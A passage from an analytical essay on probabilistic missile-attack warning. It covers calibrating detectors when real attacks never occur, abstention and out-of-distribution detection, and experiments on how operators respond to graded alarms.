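Now suppose the hypothetical detector flags the attack and 10,000 other events, and labels every alarm "50%" when the correct figure is 0.01%. Each alarm overstates the danger by a factor of 5,000. But the detector's average error across all events is only half a percentage point, because it is right about the other 990,000.

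In *Making Heads and Tails of Models with Marginal Calibration for Sparse Tagsets*, Kranzlein, Liu and Schneider (2021) faced this problem with software that assigns each word in a sentence one of several hundred linguistic tags. More than 98% of the software's confidence scores were below 0.01%. Including them all would have hidden the errors on tags with higher scores, so the researchers left out scores below a threshold before measuring calibration.

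They also calculate how much data is needed to check calibration for a rare tag. Following earlier advice, they use at least 200 scores per bin and about five bins, or 1,000 predictions of the tag. For a tag that applies to 1% of words, that means 100,000 words. By the same calculation, a category that applies to one event in a million would require a billion events, which would take five million years to collect at 200 events a year.

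Kranzlein and colleagues deal with the shortage of examples by pooling tags that are about equally rare, hypothesizing that software makes similar errors on them. A warning centre could pool attacks with another rare category, such as unannounced test launches, but it would have no evidence that the detector makes the same errors on both.

A record without attacks can still show that a detector's probabilities are too high. The sum of those probabilities is the expected number of attacks. If it passes 3 and no attack has occurred, the probabilities are too high at 95% confidence. At two false alarms a year, a detector that assigns each one a 50% probability would reach that sum in three years, while one that assigns each 0.01% would need 30,000 false alarms, or 15,000 years.

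Years without an attack can show only that a detector's stated probabilities are too high, not that they are too low. The check also assumes that the detector's errors are independent. If a detector gave each of 60 events a 5% chance of being an attack because analysts thought there was a 5% chance that the adversary had a war plan, a quiet year would count against one judgement, not 60.

### Tests for thin data

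Statisticians have developed many formal tests of whether predicted probabilities fit the outcomes. The classic one, Pearson's chi-square, sorts events into groups and compares the number of real events in each group with the number predicted:

contribution of a group = (observed − expected)² / (expected × (1 − expected / events in the group))

A large total means a poor fit. For a single group, a total above 3.84 fails at the usual 5% level. Suppose a detector gives each of a year's 200 events a one-in-a-thousand chance of being an attack, so the expected number of attacks is 0.2. The total is 0.2 if there is no attack and 3.2 if there is one, so the detector passes either way. A detector that gives each event a one-in-a-million chance would pass every year until the first attack, then fail with a total of about 5,000.

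These scores aren't even reliable as chi-square values, because the method needs a reasonable number of expected events in every group. *Goodness-of-Fit Tests and Calibration Machine-Learning Algorithms* (Ebrahim, 2026) compared about 30 tests in simulations. When each case has its own combination of readings, as it usually does with continuous measurements, the classic tests can reject good models too often or bad ones too rarely. Five alternatives detected bad models well without rejecting too many good ones. But many of the tests failed to give valid conclusions on real data about low birth weight, and Ebrahim recommends using several of them alongside a calibration plot.

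"Sparse" in Ebrahim's work means that inputs don't repeat, and the models still had plenty of examples of both outcomes. Missile warning data is sparse in this sense because no two tracks are identical. The better tests would help engineers check whether a detector correctly tells real launches from false tracks, but they don't make up for the lack of real attacks.

Binning can also hide errors, because overconfident and underconfident outputs in the same bin can cancel out. Engineers can't avoid binning after temperature scaling, since the network may never give exactly the same figure twice. In *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019) proved that binning can lower the measured calibration error but never raise it. In the worst case, a model looks perfectly calibrated while its true error is at least 49 percentage points. In their ImageNet test, a recalibrated network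 had a measured error of about 2 points with 15 bins, but finer bins showed that the error was at least twice that.

Kumar and colleagues' remedy is to restrict the detector to a fixed set of outputs. Engineers fit a smooth recalibration curve, divide the results into bins that hold equal numbers of events, and have the detector report only the average of each bin. With 100 bins, the detector has 100 possible outputs, and engineers can check each one. Fitting the curve first also reduces the number of labelled events needed. For B outputs and a target error of ε, that number grows roughly as B + 1/ε², compared with B/ε² if each bin reports its observed frequency. With 100 outputs and a target of 2 percentage points, that is roughly 2,600 events instead of 250,000, ignoring constants.

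To check the result, they use an estimate from weather forecasting that subtracts the error chance alone would produce:

estimated squared error of an output = (stated − observed)² − observed × (1 − observed) / (events − 1)

The number of events this method requires grows with the square root of the number of outputs, so 100 outputs require about a tenth as many events as they would under the ordinary method.

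Without any attacks, the observed frequency is zero, so the formula counts the whole stated probability as error and a program that always reports zero gets a perfect score. Bins that each hold the same number of events don't suit rare alarms either. If a detector flags 1% of events and has 100 bins, all its alarms land in one bin. The crew would see the same figure for an alarm that barely crossed the threshold and for one with overwhelming evidence behind it.

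### Training on an artificial mix

Designers usually distort a network's calibration before anyone tests it. To keep the network from ignoring a rare class, they may undersample the other classes, training it on every example of the rare class but only a small random share of the rest. The network then overstates the probability of the rare class. If nothing else is wrong, Bayes' rule can correct this by dividing the odds, just as it adjusts for a new base rate.

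Many researchers use Platt scaling instead, which fits a curve to labelled events at their natural mix:

log odds of a real event = a + b × network's output

Phelps, Lizotte and Woolford (2024), in *Using Platt's scaling for calibration after undersampling*, proved that this formula can't correct a network that has learned its balanced training set perfectly. When such a network's output rises from 99% to 99.99%, the odds of a real event should rise about a hundredfold. But because the formula uses the output itself, which has risen by only one percentage point, a curve that correctly multiplies the odds by 99 between 50% and 99% would raise them by only another 10%. Phelps and colleagues also proved that Platt scaling can work if the network pulls its probabilities towards 50% in a particular way. For a perfect network, replacing the output in the formula with its log odds fixes the problem.

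They then simulated cases whose true probabilities they knew. The table shows the typical (root mean squared) error of each method, in percentage points, when 0.22% of cases were real. Each method that learns a correction had a million labelled cases to learn from.

| Correction | Perfect network | Network that exaggerates towards 0 or 100% |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes' rule | 0 | 0.88 |
| Platt scaling | 0.039 | 0.086 |
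| Platt scaling on log odds | 0.006 | 0.039 |
| Platt scaling on log odds, with a flexible curve | 0.006 | 0.037 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.041 | 0.041 |

Even with the perfect network, ordinary Platt scaling severely understated the probability of the cases most likely to be real, which in missile warning would be the ones that matter. This error did not show up in the Brier score, which was the same to three significant figures for nine of the ten results in the table, all except the 0.88. With real data, nobody would know the true probabilities, so the differences among those nine would be very hard to detect.

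The most worrying result here is the one for Bayes' rule. It is exact for a perfect network, but its error is four times the average probability for an overconfident one, and neural networks are often overconfident. The safer methods learn from labelled cases, and if 0.22% of cases are real, a million cases include about 2,200 real ones. Designers of an attack detector have no real attacks to learn from, so they must either rely on Bayes' rule or fit the curve to simulated attacks.

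### Estimates that begin with a prior

Another way to deal with missing events is to add imaginary ones. Firth's method, a popular adjustment to logistic regression for small samples, does this implicitly. *Firth's logistic regression with rare events* (Puhr, Heinze and colleagues, 2016) gives an example with two groups, in which 5 of 100 people and 1 of 5 people have the event. The method in effect adds half a person with the event and half a person without it to each group. This raises the average predicted probability from 5.7% to 6.4%, and the distortion grows as events become rarer. Puhr and colleagues propose two corrections that both bring the average back to the observed frequency, which is zero for attacks.

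A Bayesian estimate makes the added information explicit as a prior, a statement of which rates seemed plausible before the data came in. Barrett and colleagues use a uniform prior, with every probability equally likely. After n cases without the event, the updated distribution and its average are:

density at p = (n + 1)(1 − p)ⁿ

average = 1 / (n + 2)

They apply it to how often officers escalate a false alarm and how often a leader would launch, but not to the base rate of attacks. Applying it to NORAD's 999 conferences shows how much the choice of prior matters. The last column again uses the detector with a likelihood ratio of 99.

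| Belief before the data | Share of attacks expected before the data | Estimate after 999 events and no attack | Chance of attack after an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 50% | 1 in 1,001 | 9% |
| Half an imaginary attack and half a non-attack | 50% | 1 in 2,000 | 4.7% |
| One imaginary attack in a million imaginary events | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,999 | 0.01% |

The first two estimates are almost entirely the imaginary attack or half-attack that the prior adds, divided by the number of real events. In the third, the data barely change the prior. An analyst who chooses the uniform prior because it looks neutral starts by expecting half of all possible threats to be attacks, which nobody at NORAD believed.

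In Barrett and colleagues' model, the uniform prior means that having fewer false alarms raises the estimated chance that any one of them escalates. Suppose there have been 30 threat assessment conferences and officers escalated none of them. The estimated chance of escalation per conference is 1 in 32. If better equipment had cut the number of conferences to 15, the estimate would be 1 in 17, because there would be less evidence to lower it from the prior's 50%. The expected number of escalations in a similar future period would fall only from 0.94 to 0.88, even though there would be half as many false alarms. Barrett and colleagues report this effect and say that their method probably overestimates some of the probabilities.

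### What engineers can measure

Some of the figures used to calculate a posterior probability are much easier to check than the posterior itself. Detectors observe non-attacks every day, so their false alarm rate can be estimated. If a detector raises ten false alarms in 1,000 ambiguous events (five years' worth at 200 a year), the 95% confidence interval for its false alarm rate is about 0.5% to 1.8%.

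Real launches can show how well a detector recognises missiles. Marsh notes that NORAD monitored test launches and used them to evaluate its system, even when intelligence had given advance notice of the test. If a detector caught all of 300 launches, we could say with 95% confidence that its missed-launch rate was below 1%. The Space Force's figures imply about five real events a month, so collecting 300 launches would take about five years.

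Neither kind of data shows how likely an attack is or exactly what one would look like to the sensors, but exercises and past periods of tension provide a little evidence about the false alarm rate in a crisis.

### Testing the likelihood ratio in parts

Supporters of probabilistic warning can reply that engineers can test a likelihood ratio without a real attack by breaking it into steps and testing each one. In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, Hellman describes the same approach to catastrophes that have never happened, in which analysts study the sequences of events that could lead to them. Engineers already do this for nuclear power and spaceflight, though Hellman sees significant challenges in applying it to nuclear deterrence.

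An attack detector's hit rate might be 99%, calculated by multiplying the chance that the satellite detects the launch (99.9%), the chance that the software classifies it as a missile (99.5%) and the chance that the predicted impact point is right (99.6%). Test launches can provide evidence on each step, but supporting the 99.9% figure alone would take about 3,000 launches without a miss.

Applying the product to an attack means assuming that results for a single missile from a known test site also hold for hundreds of missiles launched while someone jams the sensors. Suppose that assumption fails, and the hit rate in a real attack is 50% instead of 99%. With a false alarm rate of 1%, an alarm's likelihood ratio falls from 99 to 50, so it is still about half as strong as the crew thought. But silence should only halve the odds of attack, while the crew believes it divides them by 99. Tests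 on single launches are therefore a fairly safe guide to interpreting an alarm, but relying on them to interpret silence is dangerous.

The number of non-attacks also limits the likelihood ratio that tests can support. After n non-attacks without a false alarm, the true false alarm rate could still be 3/n, so the tests support a ratio of at most about n/3. Twenty years of ambiguous events, 4,000 in all, would support a ratio of about 1,300. Supporting the ratio of 50,000 that the bell-curve model gave for a typical attack score would take 150,000 non-attacks, or 750 years of ambiguous events. The Space Force tracks that many potential missile events in about two years, but most of them are probably much easier to dismiss than the ambiguous ones.

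Raising a base rate of one in a million to an even chance of attack takes a likelihood ratio of a million. Testing that directly would require three million non-attacks, which would take 15,000 years to collect, as before. Two sensors with a ratio of 1,000 each would reach a million together if their errors were independent, and engineers could test each sensor on 3,000 non-attacks in 15 years. But those tests would probably miss a shared fault like the one in the earlier two-sensor example, and such a fault would keep the combined ratio below 10,000.

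## Can a detector say that it does not recognise an event?

A detector trained only on "missile" and "not missile" cannot report that an event is unfamiliar. Softmax makes the two probabilities add up to 100%, so a new phenomenon gets one label or the other, possibly with high confidence. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a classifier trained only on cats and dogs that is shown an aeroplane. If the aeroplane has a feature that separates cats from dogs, the classifier may confidently label it as one of them.

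Training teaches the network only to separate missiles from the non-missiles in its training data, so its "not missile" label does not reliably cover everything else. If those non-missiles were reflections, fires and aircraft, the network might learn that missiles are brighter and change speed faster. It might then label a reusable rocket stage firing its engine to land as a missile, and a new type of missile with a dim plume as "not missile".

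A detector's confidence can even rise as events become less like its training data. In a two-class network, the probability depends on the gap between the two raw scores. A gap of 2 gives 88% and a gap of 4 gives 98%. If the gap grows with brightness, something twice as bright as any missile in the training data will get a higher probability than a real missile does.

### Ambiguous events and unfamiliar events

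Low confidence and unfamiliarity are different problems. A faint flash at the edge of a cloud is ambiguous if the training data contains many such flashes and half of them were missiles. An event is unfamiliar, or out-of-distribution, if the training data contains nothing like it. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) uses the term "ambiguity rejection" for declining to classify an ambiguous event and "novelty rejection" for declining to classify an unfamiliar one.

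If missiles and reflections produce the same reading, more training examples won't help the detector tell them apart, but a radar might. A conformal prediction set that contains both "attack" and "no attack" is an ambiguous result of this sort. An unfamiliar event may come from a gap in the training data, a broken sensor, gradual change in the world or an opponent's attempt to fool the software. A crew would want to know why the detector abstained, so that they could send a technician to a faulty sensor or check an ambiguous flash with a second one.

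Designers can put a separate filter in front of the classifier to compare each event with the training data. Hendrickx and colleagues say this makes the reason for an abstention clear, but the filter has no information about where the classifier makes mistakes, so designers typically use it only to detect novel events. Detecting ambiguous events requires the classifier's output.

### When abstaining costs less than answering

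Chow published the standard rule for ambiguous cases in 1970. A classifier should abstain when its chance of being wrong exceeds a threshold set by three costs, which *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) gives as:

threshold = (cost of abstaining − cost of a correct answer) / (cost of an error − cost of a correct answer)

If a correct answer carries no penalty, an abstention a penalty of 1 and an error a penalty of 5, the detector should abstain when its chance of being wrong is above 20%. It should then report "missile" when the probability of a missile is above 80%, "not missile" when it is below 20%, and abstain in between. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the rule doesn't need exact probabilities everywhere. Here, estimates of 88% and 96% both lead to "missile".

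In missile warning, a miss costs far more than a false alarm. The same reasoning then gives two separate limits, and the detector should abstain when the probability of attack, p, lies between them:

cost of abstaining / cost of a miss < p < 1 − (cost of abstaining / cost of a false alarm)

In the earlier bomber example, a needless dispersal does 10 units of harm and a failure to disperse before an attack does 990. If an abstention does 1 unit of harm, the detector should abstain when the probability of attack is between 0.1% and 90%. In peacetime, the hypothetical detector's alarm means a 0.01% chance of attack, so the detector would output "no attack". If a crisis raises the base rate to one in a thousand, the same alarm means a 9% chance, and the detector would abstain.

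The penalty for abstaining also rises as time runs out. Once the penalty reaches 9.9 units, the two limits meet at 1%, and the detector should always give an answer.

Chow's rule is optimal only if the probabilities it uses are correct. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that errors in these probabilities worsen the trade-off between misclassifying events and rejecting them, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. Separate thresholds would help less here, because the lower limit of 0.1% is in the range where nobody can check a stated probability of attack.

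### Coverage against error

In selective classification, a classifier can abstain on some events. The share it answers is called its coverage, and lowering coverage should reduce errors. The bell-curve model of the hypothetical detector illustrates this tradeoff on a test with equal numbers of attacks and non-attacks, assuming the detector abstains on the scores closest to its threshold.

| Events left unanswered | Wrong answers, as a share of all events |
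|---|---|
| None | 1.0% |
| 1.7% | 0.43% |
| 5% | 0.13% |

About one in three of the first abstentions prevents an error, but only about one in eleven of the later ones does. *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) describes the same diminishing returns under Chow's rule. Abstaining reduces errors because the detector's mistakes are concentrated near the threshold. It doesn't help with an unfamiliar event to which the detector assigns a probability of 99%.

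### How software scores unfamiliarity

Open-set recognition is the task of sorting events into known classes while rejecting those that belong to none of them. One approach is to add a class for "anything else" and train it on assorted examples. Li and colleagues tried this with a network trained to recognise keyboards and porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as the examples of "anything else". It rejected bottles and cans, which are a lot like cups, but it couldn't reliably reject hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines. A missile detector trained this way would probably also struggle to reject unfamiliar events that resemble a known class.

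Most methods instead leave the trained classifier alone and calculate a score from it. Three are common:

- **Softmax:** the event counts as unfamiliar if the highest class probability is low.
- **Energy:** the event counts as unfamiliar if log(sum of exp(score)) over all classes is low. Raw scores of 4, 2 and 1 give 4.2, while 1, −1 and −2 give 1.2. Softmax gives 84% for the top class in both cases, so it can't tell them apart.
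- **Distance:** the event counts as unfamiliar if its features, the numbers in the network's second-to-last layer, are far from the centre of every known class. The Mahalanobis distance measures this relative to how widely the training examples spread in each direction.

Li and colleagues argue that all three methods measure the wrong thing. Softmax and energy measure whether the network is unsure which known label to give, and distance measures whether the features are unusual. None of them directly measures whether the event came from somewhere other than the training data.

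In one of their experiments, they trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then measured how well distance scores picked out dogs. The AUROC, here the chance that a random dog scores as stranger than a random familiar image, was 0.537, hardly better than guessing. Training hadn't required the features that distinguish a dog from a cat, so the network hadn't learned them. Confidence scores had the opposite problem, because networks were also unsure about familiar photographs that contained several objects. The scores separated these photographs from unfamiliar images with an AUROC of only about 0.6.

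They also tested 14 networks with the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images. When the scores were based on the networks' outputs, more than 60% of the unfamiliar images also passed, on average. If missile data gave similar results, a detector that abstained on 5% of familiar events might abstain on fewer than 40% of unfamiliar ones.

Some of the usual remedies brought new problems. Training a network to give low confidence on a set of outside images improved detection on most tests, but cut accuracy by more than 10% on familiar objects in changed conditions. Measuring uncertainty about the network's parameters worked less well as training data increased, because that uncertainty shrinks even if the world still contains things the network was not trained on. Larger networks with broader training improved, but slowly.

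Li and colleagues call the whole effort to detect unfamiliar inputs misspecified. That seems too strong for inputs that look nothing like the training data, because the better methods often catch them.

### Near and distant unknowns

Recent benchmarks report results separately for "near" and "far" unknowns. Near unknowns resemble the training classes, such as an animal species missing from a set of animal photographs, while far unknowns look quite different. *Vendi Novelty Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) compares 12 methods on a network that knows 1,000 kinds of object. The table gives the rate of one type of error (accepting unknowns or rejecting familiar images) when the threshold limits the other to 5%.

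| Test set | Softmax | Vendi novelty score |
|---|---|---|
| SSB-Hard (near) | 80.9% | 70.0% |
| NINCO (near) | 61.2% | 41.9% |
| Textures (far) | 60.9% | 42.9% |
| OpenImage-O (far) | 49.3% | 25.7% |
| iNaturalist (far) | 37.3% | 15.2% |

The Vendi score had the lowest average error of the 12, at 39%. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) reports that a detector that links images to text had an error of 60.9% on NINCO and 18.2% on Textures. When the same approach had to recognise just ten kinds of object, it separated them perfectly from handwritten digits but had an error of 37% on photographs of other objects.

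No method is reliably best at spotting unknowns. In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) tested 21 methods on 56 networks that shared one design but differed in training. Whether the unknowns were near, far or more extreme explained 34% of the variation in results, and the pairing of method and network explained another 21%. More accurate networks were better at spotting unknowns up to a point, beyond which they were slightly worse. A method called SCALE had the best average rank, but its average error was 85% in the Vendi comparison, which used a different network design.

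Tuning a method on one set of unknowns can also make it worse on others. In *Attraction-Ranking Mismatch in Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Wang and Xiao (2026) chose a rule that raised AUROC by 1.1 points on held-out images from the dataset used for tuning, but lowered it in all nine runs on three other datasets. In a related experiment with ten known classes, catching 95% of near unknowns with their basic score meant rejecting 42% of familiar images. At that rate, the hypothetical detector would abstain on about 84 of its 200 ambiguous events a year. The score is a test bed rather than a leading method, but the result gives a rough idea of how many familiar events a detector might reject in order to catch nearly all unknown ones.

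Tests of such detectors can also be wrong. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) reports a detector of unfamiliar documents with an AUROC of 0.326, worse than chance. The test labelled memos as unknown although the training data included memos, so the detector correctly scored them as familiar. Removing memos from the training data and retraining raised the AUROC to 0.911. A missile warning test could make the same mistake by labelling a weapon "unknown" when the simulated training launches included it.

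Balachandran also found that a simple classifier could separate familiar from unfamiliar items almost perfectly in many clean tests if it had labelled examples of both. Detectors without those labels did worse. Similarly, Li and colleagues found that selecting the most useful features for one set of unknowns improved distance scores by more than ten points on average, but could make other sets harder to detect. The network often contains the necessary information, but designers can't tell which part to use until they have seen the unknown.

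For a warning crew, distant unknowns would include many sensor faults. Near unknowns would include new types of missile. Failing to flag these as unfamiliar would sometimes do no harm, because the detector would still be correct to label them "missile". The dangerous cases are harmless events that resemble missiles and missiles that resemble something harmless. Both are near unknowns, which current methods handle worst.

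### When detection can't be learned

Part of this weakness is mathematical. *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2022) proves that, in several settings, no method that trains only on familiar data can be sure of detecting unfamiliar data. One obstacle, according to the extended version, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024), is overlap. If familiar and unfamiliar events can produce the same reading, a detector cannot separate them. Detection can also be impossible without overlap. Fang, Li and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect one algorithm to work everywhere.

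*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) shows that a detector can learn to reject unfamiliar events if each one differs from every familiar event by more than a known distance. The detector accepts anything within that distance of a training example and rejects the rest. It never accepts an unfamiliar event, and it rejects fewer familiar ones as the training set grows. Without a guaranteed gap, unfamiliar events can lie arbitrarily close to familiar ones, and no finite training set is enough to locate the boundary.

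Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical methods may work because real data and benchmarks have convenient properties such as this gap. That is a fair reply to the pessimists for photographs, but it is weaker for missile warning, because an opponent who wants to hide an attack has a strong incentive to close the gap.

### What a crew does with "unknown"

Suppose the hypothetical detector abstains on 5% of non-attacks, or about ten events a year, and is as accurate as before on everything it classifies. Without abstentions, its false alarm and missed-detection rates are both 1%. With them, the rates depend on whether the crew treats "unknown" as an alarm, treats it as no alarm, or asks for other evidence. In the last row of the table, that evidence comes from the earlier radar detector, which sounds in 99% of attacks and 0.1% of non-attacks. The two detectors' errors are assumed to be independent.

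| Crew's response to "unknown" | False alarm rate | Attacks missed, if the detector abstains on 5% of attacks | Attacks missed, if it abstains on 50% of attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat it as an alarm | 5.95% | 0.95% | 0.5% |
| Treat it as no alarm | 0.95% | 5.95% | 50.5% |
| Wait for the radar | 0.96% | 1.0% | 1.0% |

If the crew treats every abstention as an alarm, false alarms rise from two a year to about twelve. Treating abstentions as no alarm barely reduces false alarms, and it could be disastrous if real attacks look unfamiliar to the detector. The crew wouldn't discover this problem in peacetime, because attacks are so rare that the overall abstention rate would be 5% whether the detector abstained on 5% of attacks or on half of them.

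Waiting for the radar is the safest choice in the table, but if the detector abstains at random, waiting is hardly better than using a detector that never abstains. Waiting helps much more if the detector abstains on borderline scores, as in the bell-curve example, where the false alarm rate drops to about 0.13% and the missed-detection rate to 0.18%. If the crew instead treats every borderline event as an alarm, the false alarm rate is 5.1% and the missed-detection rate is 0.13%, exactly what designers would get by lowering the threshold. An "unknown" output for ambiguous events is therefore worth having only if someone can look for more evidence.

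There may be no time to wait for the radar result, especially against a submarine-launched missile. If the result comes too late, waiting has the same effect as one of the other two responses, so the crew needs a default set before the event occurs.

Strategic Command's 2011 instruction gives partial guidance on theatre warning. Hayes quotes a passage telling the Missile Warning Center to give theatre users a "worst case" scenario while identifying information it knows to be false. An "unknown" would presumably go out as a possible missile. Under the instruction, an operator who can't classify an event risks a "mission failure" by holding it back, if it was a reportable missile, or a "false report" by releasing it, if it wasn't. Leaning towards an alarm is much more suitable for theatre warning than for reports that could lead to a nuclear launch.

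### When a lost sensor counts as evidence of attack

If a detector gives no answer during a crisis, its users may suspect hostile action. Bruce Blair wrote that NORAD worried that an unexplained sensor outage might be sabotage. According to the passages that Barrett and colleagues quote, NORAD took sabotage and jamming so seriously that, during a nuclear crisis, it treated the loss of a sensor to presumed hostile action as equivalent to a report of missiles from a sensor. Russian doctrine reportedly also allowed leaders to consider a first strike after an attack on key parts of the warning or command system.

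The reasoning has some merit. Suppose an opponent would disable a particular radar in half of all attacks, and the radar is unexpectedly out of action during only 0.1% of non-attacks. An outage then has a likelihood ratio of 500, about half that of an alarm from the earlier radar detector. But the ratio is this high only if outages are rare when there is no attack.

Abstentions would be much more common. If a detector abstains on 5% of non-attacks, an abstention has a likelihood ratio of at most 20, which it reaches only if the detector abstains on every attack. If it abstains on half of attacks, the ratio is 10. An infrared alarm has a ratio of 99, so a procedure that gave an abstention equal weight would overstate the evidence by a factor of about five or more.

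An abstention would probably be even weaker evidence of attack in a crisis, because exercises, jamming and unusual missile tests could produce events unlike the training data without an attack. If the detector then abstained on 25% of non-attacks, the likelihood ratio couldn't exceed 4. With a base rate of one in a thousand, an abstention would mean at most a 0.4% chance of attack. In the earlier example, that is enough to call a conference but not to disperse bombers.

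No public source shows that any warning centre treats an abstention as a lost sensor. Barrett and colleagues do something similar in their risk model, where an alarm that the crew can't resolve in time counts as one kind of sensor outage. If a centre did the same with abstentions, a single one could complete a "high-confidence" report under Blair's two-out-of-three rule, because strategic intelligence would already supply one positive indication in a crisis. With 16 ambiguous events in 30 days and a 5% abstention rate, the chance of at least one abstention is 56%. With five times as many events, it is over 98%.

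Clearer labels would reduce this risk. When a theatre unit's ability to give warning changes for more than two minutes, the 2011 instruction requires it to report the cause and when it expects to recover. A detector could similarly show whether it abstained because data was missing, because the evidence was balanced or because the event was unlike its training data. A crew could then check for a broken sensor before anyone treated the lack of data as a sign of attack.

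## How operators respond to graded alarms

A detector that can abstain gives its crew three possible messages instead of two. A likelihood alarm splits its alerts into levels that show how probable the event is, such as an amber "warning" and a red "alarm", while a binary alarm has only one kind of alert. In most experiments, people respond more readily to higher levels than to lower ones, and they often separate true alerts from false ones better than people with a binary alarm do. But some experiments found no benefit and one found harm. Nearly all the participants were students, and the targets they looked for were common.

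The idea goes back to 1988, when Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz asked people to keep a drifting cursor on target while also judging whether a set of four numbers contained a signal. An automated monitor helped with the numbers. Colcombe (2006) lists the four levels of its graded version in *Integrating Imperfect Automated Aids into a Multi-Task Situations*: silence, "possible signal", "likely signal" and "urgent signal". People judged the numbers better with the graded version than with a binary one, but only when the tracking was hard. Their tracking was no better or worse. Sorkin and colleagues concluded that graded displays can help people divide their attention without necessarily adding to their mental load. The evidence was thin, though, because the experiment had only four participants, as Wiczorek and Manzey (2014) point out in *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments*.

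### When the alarm is the only evidence

Wiczorek and Manzey ran a much larger test with 60 people in a simulated chemical plant. A container of product arrived every eight seconds, and an alarm system indicated whether it was faulty. Participants decided whether to repair it while also working out orders for chemicals. About 30% of containers were faulty, and the alarm's sensitivity (d′) was about 1.8. The alarm had two versions, which raised the same 68 alerts per 100 containers. The graded version divided these into 16 red alarms, of which 14 were true, and 52 amber warnings, of which at most 16 could be true.

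Half the participants had no way to check an alert. In this group, those with the binary alarm repaired the container after 67% of alerts, while those with the graded alarm repaired it after 99% of red alarms but only 31% of amber warnings. Those with the graded alarm made fewer wrong decisions. They also completed more orders, presumably because they spent less time on false alerts. The type of alarm accounted for 19% of the variation in wrong decisions and 11% of the variation in orders completed, after excluding variation due to other effects in the experiment.

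This is good evidence that people use the levels. People who hear many false alarms tend to respond slowly or not at all (the "cry wolf" effect), and here they did so mainly with amber warnings. That was sensible in this game, because players lost two points for either a missed fault or a needless repair, so a repair was worthwhile only if a fault was more likely than not. In the earlier bomber example, however, dispersal was worthwhile at any chance of attack above 1%, so a crew that ignored two-thirds of its amber warnings would be making a serious mistake.

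People also waste information through probability matching, which Zirk, Wiczorek and Manzey describe as responding to roughly the same share of alerts as prove true. Suppose 29 of 100 warnings are true, and missing a true warning is as harmful as responding to a false one. Ignoring every warning leads to 29 wrong decisions, while responding to 29 at random leads to about 41.

Zirk and colleagues compared four alarm systems in the same simulated plant, again with 30% of containers faulty and no way to check. They analysed data from 59 students and told each one how often the alarm's messages had been right.

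| Alarm system | Share of alerts that were true, by level |
|---|---|
| Binary, low threshold | 43% |
| Binary, high threshold | 69% |
| Three messages (two alert levels) | 88%, 29% |
| Four messages (three alert levels) | 88%, 50%, 18% |

Users performed best with the high-threshold binary alarm, which Zirk and colleagues had not expected. They missed the fewest faults, even though the alarm itself missed more than any of the others. At the sensitivity the researchers chose, the low-threshold alarm misses about one of 30 faults and the high-threshold alarm misses about eight. But someone who responds to a random 43% of the low-threshold alerts also ignores about 17 of the 29 faults that the alarm catches. Users of the high-threshold alarm did what it indicated, and all made the same number of errors.

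The system with three alert levels beat the low-threshold binary alarm, while the one with two levels was not significantly better than that alarm. But ten of the 14 people with three levels ignored nearly all the lowest warnings, and half the group treated the middle level almost like a full alarm. They were using the graded alarm much like a binary one with a high threshold. Zirk and colleagues also cite a 1991 experiment by Shurtleff in which people sorted shapes into friends and foes. Systems with four and eight levels beat a binary one, but no graded system beat another.

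A high-threshold attack alarm would be a poor choice despite this result. The high-threshold system did well because students ignored so many alerts from the others. A warning centre can deal with that by requiring crews to assess and report every alert, but no procedure would let a crew catch an attack that the software never showed them. Zirk and colleagues doubt that designers would accept an alarm that misses so much, and suggest three alert levels as a compromise.

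### When people can check for themselves

Warning crews can usually look for more evidence by calling a sensor site or waiting for radar. Similarly, the other half of Wiczorek and Manzey's participants could open a picture of the container and count the marks on it, which gave them a definite answer.

| Alert | Repaired, with no way to check | Repaired at once, although checking was possible | Checked first |
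|---|---|---|---|
| Binary alarm | 67% | 1% | 92% |
| Amber warning | 31% | 1% | 92% |
| Red alarm | 99% | 63% | 37% |

When checking was allowed, the two groups made equally few wrong decisions. People with the graded alarm still did better on the ordering task, because they skipped many checks after red alarms. Wiczorek and Manzey also claim in their abstract that checking slowed the ordering task only for people with the binary alarm. Their test for that difference did not find one, so the claim is weak.

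Their check was quick and always gave the right answer. They contrast it with an experiment that Bustamante published in 2008, in which even a full check left at least 12% uncertainty. In that experiment, access to more information helped users of the binary alarm but not users of the graded one. Perhaps an uncertain check isn't worth the effort when the alarm has already given a rough probability. Wiczorek, Balaud and Manzey, in *Investigating benefits of likelihood alarm systems in presence of alarm validity information*, treat the time and effort of checking as a separate factor to study. For a warning crew, checking often takes several minutes.

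Colcombe's results are the main evidence against graded alarms when people can see the raw data. In each of four experiments, 12 student pilots watched a cockpit display of nearby aircraft and clicked on any that would pass within three nautical miles. Half of the aircraft were on such a course. The pilots also had a second task, either tracking a cursor or doing mental arithmetic on flight headings, altitudes and speeds. The experiments compared a binary alert with one that had an extra orange level between "safe" and "conflict".

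The graded alert never improved overall performance on the second task, and in the first experiment it increased tracking error by about 7%. With the graded alert, pilots in the two arithmetic experiments took longer to respond to conflicts (8.5 seconds rather than 7.4 in one, and 8.4 rather than 7.1 in the other). It improved accuracy only when both the alerts and the arithmetic were spoken.

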